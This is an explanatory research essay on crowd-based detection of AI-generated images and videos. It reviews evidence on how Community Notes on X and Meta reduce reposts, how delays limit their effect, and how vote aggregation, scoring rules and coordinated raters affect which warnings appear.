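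In a similar case, several users complained about an AI-generated video that a Facebook account posted in June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran. Meta responded only after one of them appealed to the Board, according to the news site GMX. Neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers had reviewed the video, TechSpot reports, and Meta's labels often depend on the uploader admitting that AI was involved. People who want to deceive others have no reason to admit it. These two cases cannot show how Meta handles reports in general, because users whose reports succeed have nothing to appeal.

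### Where Meta's own notes stand

People in Scotland would not have seen a note on the councillor's video even if someone had written one, because Meta shows notes only where it has fully launched its version of Community Notes. As of September 2026, that was only the United States. Meta was starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, where people could sign up as contributors but notes were not yet being published, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States but keeps them elsewhere for now.

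Meta's system covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads and uses X's open-source algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025). Contributors must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. Every note must link to a source, which is hard for someone whose only evidence is a visible flaw in the image, such as a sixth finger. If contributors agree on a note, Meta can copy it onto identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, so a single warning could cover many reposts.

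*Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that only 900 of Meta's notes became visible in the first six months, while Meta put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because one fact-check can produce labels on many posts. By September 2026, Meta said it was putting notes on twice as many US posts a day as it had labelled under its old fact-checking program.

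The notes do not seem to cover the same claims, however. Indicator found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that its program is newer and needs time. Professional fact-checkers choose claims they consider important, so the 3.0% does not measure coverage of AI-generated birthday pictures, which may be higher or lower.

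Both companies also try to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Meta notifies some users who reposted it, commented on it or requested a note. In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would send users direct messages about notes, although Hutchinson (2026) points out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already seemed to have a similar procedure. Someone who commented "Happy birthday" on a synthetic picture might therefore learn a day later that it was AI-generated, while someone who only viewed it might not.

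## What a displayed note does to a post's spread

People may be less willing to share a post when they see a public note on it. This effect is hard to measure because reposting usually slows within a day, so some of the drop after a note appears would have happened without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate how the same post would have spread if the note had stayed hidden.

### Comparing posts with and without a public note

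Chrysidis and colleagues report that in X's own test during the pilot, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. This figure measures individual decisions, but a post's total spread depends on many such decisions in a row.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post whose note became public with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of posts without public notes that had closely matched its engagement until the note appeared. After that, the posts with public notes received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than their controls. Views fell by only about 14%, so many people still saw the posts, now with notes attached.

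Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated an even larger effect. They collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts with at least one proposed note, including 36,073 with a public note. They paired posts with and without public notes, matching them on features such as the topic and the author's followers. Public notes reduced reposts by 62% over roughly the next 12 hours. The version published in *Nature Communications* gives 61.2%, according to JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*.

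In both studies, someone had also written notes on the comparison posts, but the public never saw them. The estimates therefore measure the effect of displaying a warning after someone has already noticed a problem.

The effect grew with time. In Chuai's data, reposts were 39% lower in the first hour after the note appeared and 68% lower in the twelfth. One likely reason is that preventing a repost also prevents the reposts it would have led to. If every viewer is 30% less likely to share a post, direct reposts fall by 30%, reposts of those reposts by 51%, and reposts at the next step by 66%. This may also explain why both studies found larger effects than X's test of individual decisions.

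Slaughter and colleagues' findings about the shape of the spread fit this explanation. Posts with notes had shorter chains of reposts than comparable posts of similar reach, but the chains branched no less widely. A long chain carries a post far beyond the author's followers, so a note may protect strangers more than it protects those followers.

Neither study could assign notes at random. If a broadcaster exposes a fake video just as contributors approve a note on it, the note's estimated effect will include the broadcaster's. Reposts in Chuai's two groups followed similar trends before the notes appeared. This makes a lasting difference between the groups unlikely, but does not rule out the influence of events that coincided with the notes.

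Notes cut reposts by 64% for posts with images or videos and by 54% for posts without them. This is encouraging for warnings about synthetic media, although the posts with images or videos also include genuine photographs with false captions. The effect was weaker for political posts (58%) and for accounts with many followers (56%).

Some authors delete a post once it has a public note, which stops its spread more completely than the note alone. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold with those just below it, and found that public notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion. A study described by the University of Rochester found a smaller difference, with authors 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public.

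### Why an earlier study found no reduction

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that Community Notes had reduced retweets or likes of misleading posts. They compared engagement before and after X made notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. They also compared misleading posts with and without public notes, and again found no significant reduction. They suggested that the notes came too late.

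The two results are compatible because the 46% and 62% figures cover only the period after a note appears, whereas the roll-out study included all of a post's engagement, both before and after the note. Chuai and colleagues did a similar calculation in their later study and found that notes had prevented only about 15% of the reposts that posts with public notes would otherwise have received in their first 36 hours. Slaughter and colleagues put the reduction over a post's whole life at about 12%.

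Most misleading posts never get a public note, which makes the overall effect smaller still. In the later Chuai data, about 15% of posts with a proposed note had a public one. If notes prevented 15% of the reposts on those posts and none on the rest, the average reduction would be about 2%. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a change that small, because repost counts vary widely between posts.

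Notes also seem to have had less effect when they were new. They cut later reposts by about 25% in each of the first two months after the US roll-out, compared with 70% after 21 months. The earlier study's data ended in April 2023, so it mostly covered the period when notes had less effect.

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how quickly a note loses its value. In Chuai's data, posts with public notes had received half of their 36-hour reposts after an average of 6.25 hours. If half of the remaining reposts occur in every 6.25-hour period, the share still to come after *t* hours is:

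0.5^(*t* ÷ 6.25)

A note can only reduce the reposts that come after it appears. The median AI-generated video on X gets its first note after 11.3 hours, when about 29% of its reposts are still to come. Cutting those by 46% removes about 13% of the video's total reposts.

That is a best case, because contributors still have to rate the note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first "Helpful" note, and Chuai's figure is 18.1 hours. The table applies both estimates of a note's effect to a range of delays.

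| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Total removed by a 46% cut | Total removed by a 62% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 51% | 24% | 32% |
| 11.3 hours | 29% | 13% | 18% |
| 15.3 hours | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 7% | 3% | 4% |

The model's result is fairly close to that of Chuai and colleagues' simulation, in which displaying every note two hours after the post would have reduced total reposts by 53%. The model probably understates the benefit slightly, because the 6.25 hours come from posts on which notes had already reduced later reposts. Without notes, the reposts would have continued for longer.

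The measured reduction of about 15% is larger than the 6–8% in the table for a note at the median delay of 18.1 hours because early notes prevent far more reposts than late ones. If a note cuts later reposts by 62%, one shown after six hours and another after 30 hours would prevent 32% and 2% of reposts, an average of 17%. If both appeared after 18 hours, each would prevent about 8%. A platform can therefore limit the spread of fakes more by speeding up some notes a lot than by speeding up all of them a little.

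Ordinary posts fade much faster than the ones in Chuai's data. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that a typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. If a fake spread at that pace, less than 1% of its views would still be to come after 11.3 hours, and a note would be almost useless. But posts that attract notes tend to keep spreading.

Most of these delays date from before AI systems wrote notes. Miller and colleagues report that X has displayed 86% more notes per day since it began allowing AI writers. Some posts now take nine minutes or less to reach the largest list that AI writers work from, although the median is about three hours.

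But rating took about six hours in R Street's data, whether a person or an AI system had written the note. If raters still need six hours, even a note written the moment a fake appears would prevent only about a quarter to a third of its reposts. A note that an AI system writes after three hours would appear after nine and prevent about 17–23%. Writing notes faster helps, but raters would also have to work faster to stop most of the spread.

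### Do AI-generated posts spread further?

Delay matters more if synthetic media spreads further than other misleading content. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-generated posts with other posts that had "Helpful" notes. An AI model was used to identify the AI-generated posts from the text of their notes. The first version of the paper covered 91,452 misleading posts, and a later revision covered 82,076, of which 6,024 were AI-generated.

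The AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers, averaging about 596,000 in the revised data compared with 882,000 for the others. A few very large accounts probably pull both averages up. The AI-generated posts were also more often about entertainment and somewhat less negative in tone.

AI-generated posts nevertheless attracted more engagement than other misleading posts in both versions. In the first, they received about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views, after the researchers adjusted for followers, account age and type of media. The revised figures are 16%, 19% and 12%, which makes the advantage in likes considerably smaller.

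Part of the advantage may come from how posts enter the sample. A note needs about ten ratings to become public, so a fake from a small account usually has to spread widely before enough contributors see it, and the data omit thousands of synthetic pictures that nobody shared. If AI-generated posts need more exposure than other posts before anyone recognises them, the ones that get notes will look unusually viral even if the average synthetic picture is not.

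Notes arrive later on AI-generated videos, but this explains little of the gap. These videos wait two hours longer for a note than miscaptioned ones do. In the timing model, if rating takes another six hours, that delay would give them only 2–3% more reposts.

A displayed note may reduce the spread of an AI-generated post more than that of an average post, since notes had stronger effects on posts with images or videos and on posts from accounts with fewer followers. But Chuai and colleagues did not estimate the effect for AI-generated posts separately.

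### Beliefs, copies and earlier viewers

A drop in reposts does not show that anyone changed their mind. Someone who still believes a video may not share it because the note would make them look gullible, much as some of Asch's subjects gave answers they did not believe. Repost counts also miss people who never repost anything, some of whom may realise from the note that the video is fake. In experiments that measured beliefs directly, notes on AI-generated images had modest effects.

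Engagement data also do not show whether the note was right. A mistaken note on a genuine photograph would presumably reduce the photograph's spread too, suppressing real evidence. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That result may not apply to notes about synthetic images, because there is often no published source to check the images against.

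People whose posts receive notes do not seem to change their behaviour much. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that their later posts drew fewer replies, mainly in the first week, but did not detect a drop in the misleading content they posted. They also seem to keep their followers, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). Someone who posts synthetic videos for attention can therefore lose some reposts on one video and publish the next to much the same followers.

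Copies of a fake can also keep spreading after one post gets a note. The news organisation ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts that made debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas conflict and found that about 80% had no note. Some images and videos had a note on one post but not on another. Studies that follow individual posts would miss any users who share an unmarked copy instead, so they may overstate how much a note reduces the spread of the image or video itself.

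Even if a note stops every later repost, it doesn't help people who have already scrolled past the post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research showing that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. ProPublica found that notes typically reached only a fraction of the original post's audience, although X's figures undercount views of notes. Most viewers never like, repost or reply, so X's notifications may not reach them, and they may keep believing the video was real.

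## Designs that reward accurate dissent and not contrarian noise

X could show more correct warnings by relaxing its bridging requirement, but it would also show more false alarms. It is harder to give accurate dissent more weight without doing the same for other dissent.

Contrarian noise is dissent that is no more likely when the crowd is wrong than when it is right. Someone who calls 30% of synthetic items and 30% of real items fake produces only noise. Their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not change anyone's mind. But if half of all items are synthetic, half of those warnings will still be correct, and each correct one will look as if the person spotted a fake that the crowd missed.

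A platform that believed every lone warning would do badly, because among thousands of commenters someone will suspect almost anything. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found a similar problem with only about six people rating each video. The study asked 200 people how likely videos were to be deepfakes and compared ways of combining their ratings. One rule used the most suspicious rating for each video. On a benchmark of YouTube footage, this rule was right only 56.8% of the time, compared with an average of 74.3% for individuals. The published scores imply that it flagged nearly every deepfake and about 86% of the real videos.

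### Judging before seeing the comments

A platform could hide reactions from some viewers, ask them whether an item is real or AI-generated, and only then load the comments. Each answer would be a private impression, so no cascade could form and every answer would add evidence. Answering first might also help viewers resist group pressure, since students in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment yielded to the group much less often when they had written down an answer.

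Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, collected such answers for 50 short videos, half of them deepfakes. Paid participants were right 66% of the time, while the average of their answers was right on 76% of the videos. Among volunteers who rated at least ten videos, the figures were 72% and 86%.

Participants then saw a computer model's estimate and could revise their answers. This raised the paid participants' accuracy to 73%, but the model gave an additional deepfake, of Kim Jong-un, only a 2% chance of being fake. After people saw that estimate, the share who recognized the deepfake fell from 56% to 34%. A platform that had stored the original answers would still have a record that most viewers had spotted the deepfake.

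Independent judgment can also settle a disagreement. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining a person with an AI system. In one, the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who had seen neither judgment decided whenever they disagreed. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, which ranged from skin cancer to Groh's deepfakes, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

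People who had already formed an opinion usually kept it. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time, while fresh tiebreakers accepted it 71% of the time. But the tiebreakers were also easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had made a judgment before seeing it.

By these figures, a tiebreaker helps if the dissenting adviser is right in at least 47% of disagreements. The AI systems easily met that standard, but many commenters would not. The careful warners in the earlier example were right only 42% of the time when 5% of images were synthetic. A platform should therefore send a warning to fresh judges only if it has a reasonable chance of being correct, given who made it or the type of content.

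Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining answers from earlier experiments rather than running it live. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. It sometimes did worse than AI advice with explanations when people's own judgments were close to chance, as they are for many AI-generated faces.

Even when people judge separately, a majority vote can overrule an accurate minority. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), ten people judged each of 96 videos, three-quarters of which contained manipulated sound, images or both. On a set of very short clips, individuals missed 54.7% of the manipulated videos, but the majority missed 72.2%. When fewer than half of viewers can spot a fake, adding more viewers makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. The vote did reduce false alarms, since individuals wrongly flagged 22.5% of authentic videos and the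 majority flagged only one of the 12.

### Collab and marks on the video itself

Collab, a browser plugin, lets viewers show each other which parts of a video look wrong. They draw a box around a suspect region, choose a label such as "unnatural skin", state how confident they are and can add a reason. An algorithm merges overlapping boxes and colours them according to how confident the viewers are and how much they agree.

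To test it, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collab*, had 90 people spend a week on an imitation of X containing 240 videos, half of them deepfakes. One group used the full plugin, another saw other people's marks unmerged, and a third saw only their own marks. Accuracy with the full plugin was 88.1%. The paper's introduction gives 79.7% for the group that saw unmerged marks, but the results table implies about 85% for that group and about 80% for the group that saw only their own. Only the difference between the full plugin and no shared marks was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports showing people each other's marks, but gives little evidence that merging them helps.

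The study also does not test having people judge content before they see other people's marks, because those marks appeared by default. Some participants chose to finish their own annotations before looking at the others, but the plugin did not require this. It hid labels and confidence levels until the viewer hovered over a box, which may have limited conformity.

The marks seem to have drawn attention to details that viewers could check. Users of the full plugin drew boxes with a median size of about 2% of the frame, compared with 6% for people who saw no shared marks. They also used the vague label "mismatch" for 24% of their annotations, compared with 37–45% in the other groups. A box around a blurred jaw points to a specific detail, as the comment "Look at the arms" does and "It's fake" does not.

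However, participants could mark what looked suspicious but not vouch for footage they recognized as authentic. The plugin's scores imply that its users wrongly flagged about 13% of real videos, compared with 22% for those who saw no shared marks. At 13%, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct in a feed where 5% of videos were fake. The actual rate might differ, because the researchers asked participants to look for suspicious videos and annotate at least five a day.

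### Giving more weight to confident judges

In an ordinary vote, someone who is 51% sure counts as much as someone who is 99% sure. Averaging people's probabilities instead lets a confident minority win. If four people are 95% sure that a video is fake and six put the chance at 40%, the average is 62%, so the crowd's verdict is "fake" even though most people lean towards "real".

In Postiglione and colleagues' data, averaging was right 88.1% of the time on the YouTube footage, compared with 82.1% for a majority vote. On home videos, the figures were 92.8% and 89.7%. Ties, which are common with six judges, may account for some of the difference. Averaging worked because participants tended to be more confident when they were right. On a scale from 50% to 100%, their mean confidence on the YouTube footage was 87% for correct answers and 74% for incorrect ones. Groh and colleagues also found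 that confident answers were much more reliable than hesitant ones.

The pattern may not hold for other material. *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which the poorest detectors of AI-generated faces were the most confident. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people who felt sure about faces also tended to feel sure about voices, although skill at one did not carry over to the other, which suggests that confidence is partly a habit.

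AI systems can be similarly overconfident. When Kim and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick on portraits, its average confidence was 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%. A platform that gave such a model extra weight for sounding sure would make its errors more influential.

Participants in these studies also had little reason to exaggerate. If a platform announced that confident votes counted more, anyone who wanted to influence the result could claim to be 100% sure every time. Collab is especially vulnerable to this because it multiplies a user's confidence in an annotation by their average past confidence. A person who is always certain therefore gets the most weight, whether or not they are usually right. In the experiment, the least accurate group was also the most confident, averaging 93% compared with 87% for users of the full plugin.

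### Giving more weight to accurate judges

Weighting judges by their track record, which is harder to fake than confidence, helped little when Postiglione and colleagues tested it. They weighted each judge by their accuracy on other videos, and the crowd's accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 89.0% on the YouTube footage and did not change on the home videos.

One reason may be that the weights were too similar. Under their scheme, a judge who is right 80% of the time has 1.33 times the influence of one who is right 60% of the time. If each judge is equally accurate on real and fake videos, and they judge independently, Bayes' rule gives the better judge about 3.4 times as much influence. Weighting by raw accuracy also gives someone who guesses at random half the influence of a perfect judge, although random guesses should have no influence.

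Soprano and colleagues tried a different system that ignored judges who seemed to do no better than chance. On the short clips, it caught 13 of 36 manipulated videos, compared with ten for the majority vote, but wrongly flagged three of 12 authentic ones instead of one. On a set of longer clips, it caught 24 manipulated videos instead of 20 and wrongly flagged two authentic ones instead of one. Overall accuracy rose slightly because most of the videos were manipulated, but a "manipulated" verdict became weaker evidence, with its likelihood ratio falling from 3.3 to 1.4 on the short clips and from 6.7 to 4.0 on the longer ones.

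These differences depend on very few videos and were not significant. The track records were also short, with each judge's weight based on their answers to only three other videos. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a system by overall accuracy alone, because this one would have looked like an improvement while making each alarm less trustworthy.

Hegeman and Trueblood, in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, went further and corrected each person's systematic errors. They used 32 faces with known answers to learn how each person's judgments related to the truth, then combined the corrected judgments on other faces. Simple averaging failed, weighting by performance helped somewhat, and the corrections worked best. For example, if someone calls real faces fake more often than synthetic ones, the correction treats their "fake" judgments as evidence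 that a face is real, whereas giving them a small positive weight would still push the crowd's answer in the wrong direction.

Such corrections are only as good as the test items they are based on. A person's errors may change when a new image generator appears, and a record of judging faces is little evidence of skill with voices. Credentials are a poor substitute for testing. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that some ordinary participants outperformed the "super-recognisers" in Dunn's experiment.

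Ordinary comments also make poor track records, because a platform has a record of what a user flags but not of what the user accepts as real. A commenter could build a perfect record by flagging only obvious fakes, such as pictures with six-fingered hands, then use that reputation to cast doubt on a genuine photograph. Random test items would avoid this problem. Someone who wrongly flags 20% of real items has an 11% chance of flagging none of 10 real test items, but only about a 1% chance of flagging none of 20.

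The test items also need answers that do not come from the crowd. Community Notes instead checks new contributors' ratings against each note's eventual status, so if that status is wrong, a rater who was right loses credit. Original footage or an admission from the creator would be a better source of answers, although the items investigators can resolve may be easier than the rest.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

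Viewers' doubts can be strong evidence that a video is fake even when fewer than half of them doubt it. In Soprano and colleagues' study of short clips, viewers labeled manipulated videos "manipulated" in 45% of judgments, compared with 22.5% for authentic videos. A video that nearly half of viewers doubt therefore deserves more suspicion than the majority verdict suggests. But a platform would need to know how many people would doubt a comparable authentic video, and that number varies from video to video.

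In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to choose an answer using only the crowd's responses. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 35% say "fake" but people predicted only 20% would, the rule selects "fake", even though 65% said "real".

Suppose 35% of viewers would call a convincing fake "fake", and 15% would say the same of a similar real item. Viewers know roughly how others react to both kinds of item, but not which kind they are looking at, so their predictions of the share who will say "fake" should fall between 15% and 35%. The actual share will be higher than the average prediction if the item is fake and lower if it is real. The rule can therefore find the right answer even when only a minority gives it, without anyone having to identify the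 experts.

The rule fails if real items attract more doubt than fakes, as they did in Kramer and colleagues' experiment with matched faces. With realistic predictions, it would then mislabel both real and fake items. It can also fail if people misjudge how others will answer. If viewers in the example above expected 40% to say "fake" and only 35% did, the rule would select "real".

Small crowds add random errors. With 20 respondents and an average prediction of 20%, the rule would miss the fake in the example about 12% of the time and wrongly flag the real item about 17% of the time. With 100 respondents, it would almost never miss the fake but would still flag the real item about 7% of the time.

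Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on general knowledge, US state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. No one appears to have published a test of it on synthetic media. Groh, Postiglione and Soprano's teams did not ask participants to predict one another's answers, so researchers cannot apply the rule to those teams' data.

A hostile group could also exploit it. On the real item in the example, the group's members could all answer "fake" and predict that nobody else would. This would raise the actual share of "fake" answers and lower the average prediction, so a group of only about 5% of respondents could change the verdict.

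### Rewarding honest probabilities

People may also need a reason to report what they believe. A scoring rule scores each report once the truth is known, and under a "proper" scoring rule, people get their best expected score by being honest. One example is squared error, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability that the content is fake and the outcome, which is 1 if it is fake and 0 if it is real.

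Suppose a user thinks an item is 30% likely to be fake. An honest report of 30% has an expected loss of:

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If the user bluffs and reports 90%, the expected loss is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57

If a user's actual belief is *p* and they report *r*, their expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The user controls only the second term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

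A prize for beating the crowd can encourage users to exaggerate. Suppose 100 users all think an item is 30% likely to be fake, and the one with the lowest loss wins. If everyone reports honestly, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one user reports 90% instead, that user wins alone whenever the item is fake, which happens 30% of the time. Exaggerating greatly increases the user's expected loss, but it also makes them 30 times more likely to win, and there is no penalty for coming last.

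Research on forecasting contests has found the same problem. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest have an incentive to exaggerate whatever sets them apart. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found something similar in 2007 for forecasters who care about their rank. Jens Witkowski and colleagues later designed contests that restore the incentive to be honest by choosing winners by lottery, with better scores giving better odds.

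Social media can resemble the badly designed contest. A user who was the first to call a famous video fake may gain followers, and people may soon forget their false alarms. If a correct warning earns *G* points and a false one loses *L*, a user gains on average by warning only when their belief that the item is fake exceeds *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). With no penalty, they always gain on average by warning. If a false alarm loses three times as many points as a correct warning earns, the user should speak up only when more than 75% sure.

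A platform can also pay people for improving on the crowd, an idea that the economist Robin Hanson developed for prediction markets. The user's reward is the crowd's squared error minus their own, so it can be negative. If the crowd puts the chance of a fake at *c* and the user honestly reports a well-founded belief of *p*, the expected reward is:

(*p* − *c*)²

If the crowd estimates a 5% chance and a user correctly estimates 30%, the user gains 0.0625 on average. Someone who agrees with the crowd gains nothing. If the crowd's 5% is correct, a contrarian who says 30% loses 0.0625 on average. The table compares this reward with the others for a user who thinks the chance is 30%.

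| Reward | Honest report of 30% | Bluff of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Improvement on a crowd estimate of 5% | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| Chance of a prize for the best of 100 users | 1% | 30% |

Paying for improvement comes closest to rewarding accurate dissent and penalising noise. But it requires that the platform eventually establish the truth and that users have something to lose. Without that stake, someone could make opposite bluffs from two accounts and abandon the account that lost.

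### How bridging compares

Bridging offers some protection against bluffs. A writer who is 30% sure cannot get a note accepted just by sounding 90% sure, because the note must persuade raters from both camps. Writers whose notes fail can also lose privileges.

But bridging rewards writers for predicting agreement rather than the truth. A contributor who is 90% sure that a political video is fake has little reason to write a note that one camp will reject. Improvement scoring would reward the note once the video was shown to be fake, even if half the raters had rejected it.

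This weakness affects real notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared 1.9 million notes and their 135 million ratings with data on political views in 13 countries. They concluded that Community Notes' design causes it to moderate polarizing content too little.

One post with the false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles drew 4.6 million views, and none of the dozens of corrective notes reached consensus, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026).

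### Coordinated raters and mass-produced warnings

People can also exploit the need for agreement. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They regularly wrote notes, sometimes in identical words, saying that posts by Conservative politicians needed no correction, and they voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Visible notes disappeared from the 84 posts they targeted more often than usual.

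Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and not all of their arguments were wrong. The comparison also does not prove that their votes removed every lost note, since other people may also oppose notes on prominent politicians' posts. However, a simulation by researchers at Indiana University Bloomington supports the suspicion. It found that bad-faith raters could suppress accurate notes they targeted if they made up 5–20% of all raters.

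Bridging can increase a small group's power. In the earlier example, 70% of raters in each camp liked note B, but one camp had 90 raters and the other had ten. If two hostile accounts replaced two typical members of the smaller camp, the note's raw vote would fall only from 70% to about 69%, but its helpfulness score would drop from 0.2 to 0.13. X's algorithm has additional safeguards, but any system that requires both sides to agree gives extra influence to the side with fewer raters.

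Bad-faith raters can therefore hide a correct warning more easily than they can get a false one shown. This helps protect authentic footage, but a propagandist who posts a deepfake only needs to keep the warning hidden for the few hours when most of the sharing happens.

Influence can become concentrated in a few users even when nobody conspires. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes (2026)* reports that a small minority of users produced a disproportionate share of ratings between 2021 and 2025. These users may be conscientious, but their biases affect far more notes than other people's do, and anyone who takes over their accounts gains the same influence.

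Automation can produce warnings on a similar scale. X's most active note writer was a cybersecurity company, Web3 Antivirus, whose automated process posts notes about cryptocurrency scams, according to Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup*. Many of these notes may be useful, and their number alone does not make them noise. But if a thousand accounts used the same AI detector to flag pictures, a platform should count their warnings as roughly one judgment.

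Choosing judges at random would be a stronger defence than examining suspicious accounts afterwards. The five accounts in the UK could choose which posts to target. If a hostile group controlled 1% of all accounts and the platform invited 100 random users to judge an item, the chance of inviting five or more of the group's members would be about 0.3%. The group would need roughly five to defeat the surprisingly popular rule in the earlier example. Random selection helps much less if most ordinary users ignore the invitation while the hostile accounts always accept, or if accounts are so easy to create that the group can control far more than 1%.

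### What has worked outside the laboratory

Bridging is the only one of these designs with extensive field evidence on synthetic media. X has used it on thousands of AI-generated posts, and displaying a note on a post reduces later sharing. This evidence shows that people respond to the notes, but not that bridging selects accurate dissent better than another rule would.

The other designs have weaker support, as the table shows.

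| Design | Evidence on synthetic media | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on videos | Higher accuracy when people saw others' marks | Imitation of X for one week |
| Averaging confidence | Better than majority voting on deepfake videos | Online experiments |
| Track-record weights | Small or uncertain gains; correcting individual biases looks more promising | Recalculated from experimental judgments |
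| Independent tiebreaker | Better than showing people AI advice | Recalculated from experimental judgments |
| Surprisingly popular rule | No published test found | Experiments on other subjects |
| Rewards for improving on the crowd | No published test found | Theory, and prediction markets on other subjects |

Elmas's study of r/RealOrAI provides some field evidence for pooling opinions. However, the forum's members could read each other's comments before replying, so the result does not show how well they would have done if they had judged before reading those comments.

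X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, which lets researchers test other ways of weighting existing ratings without changing the platform. They cannot use those records to test the surprisingly popular rule or a design in which people judge before seeing the comments, because both require answers that X does not collect.
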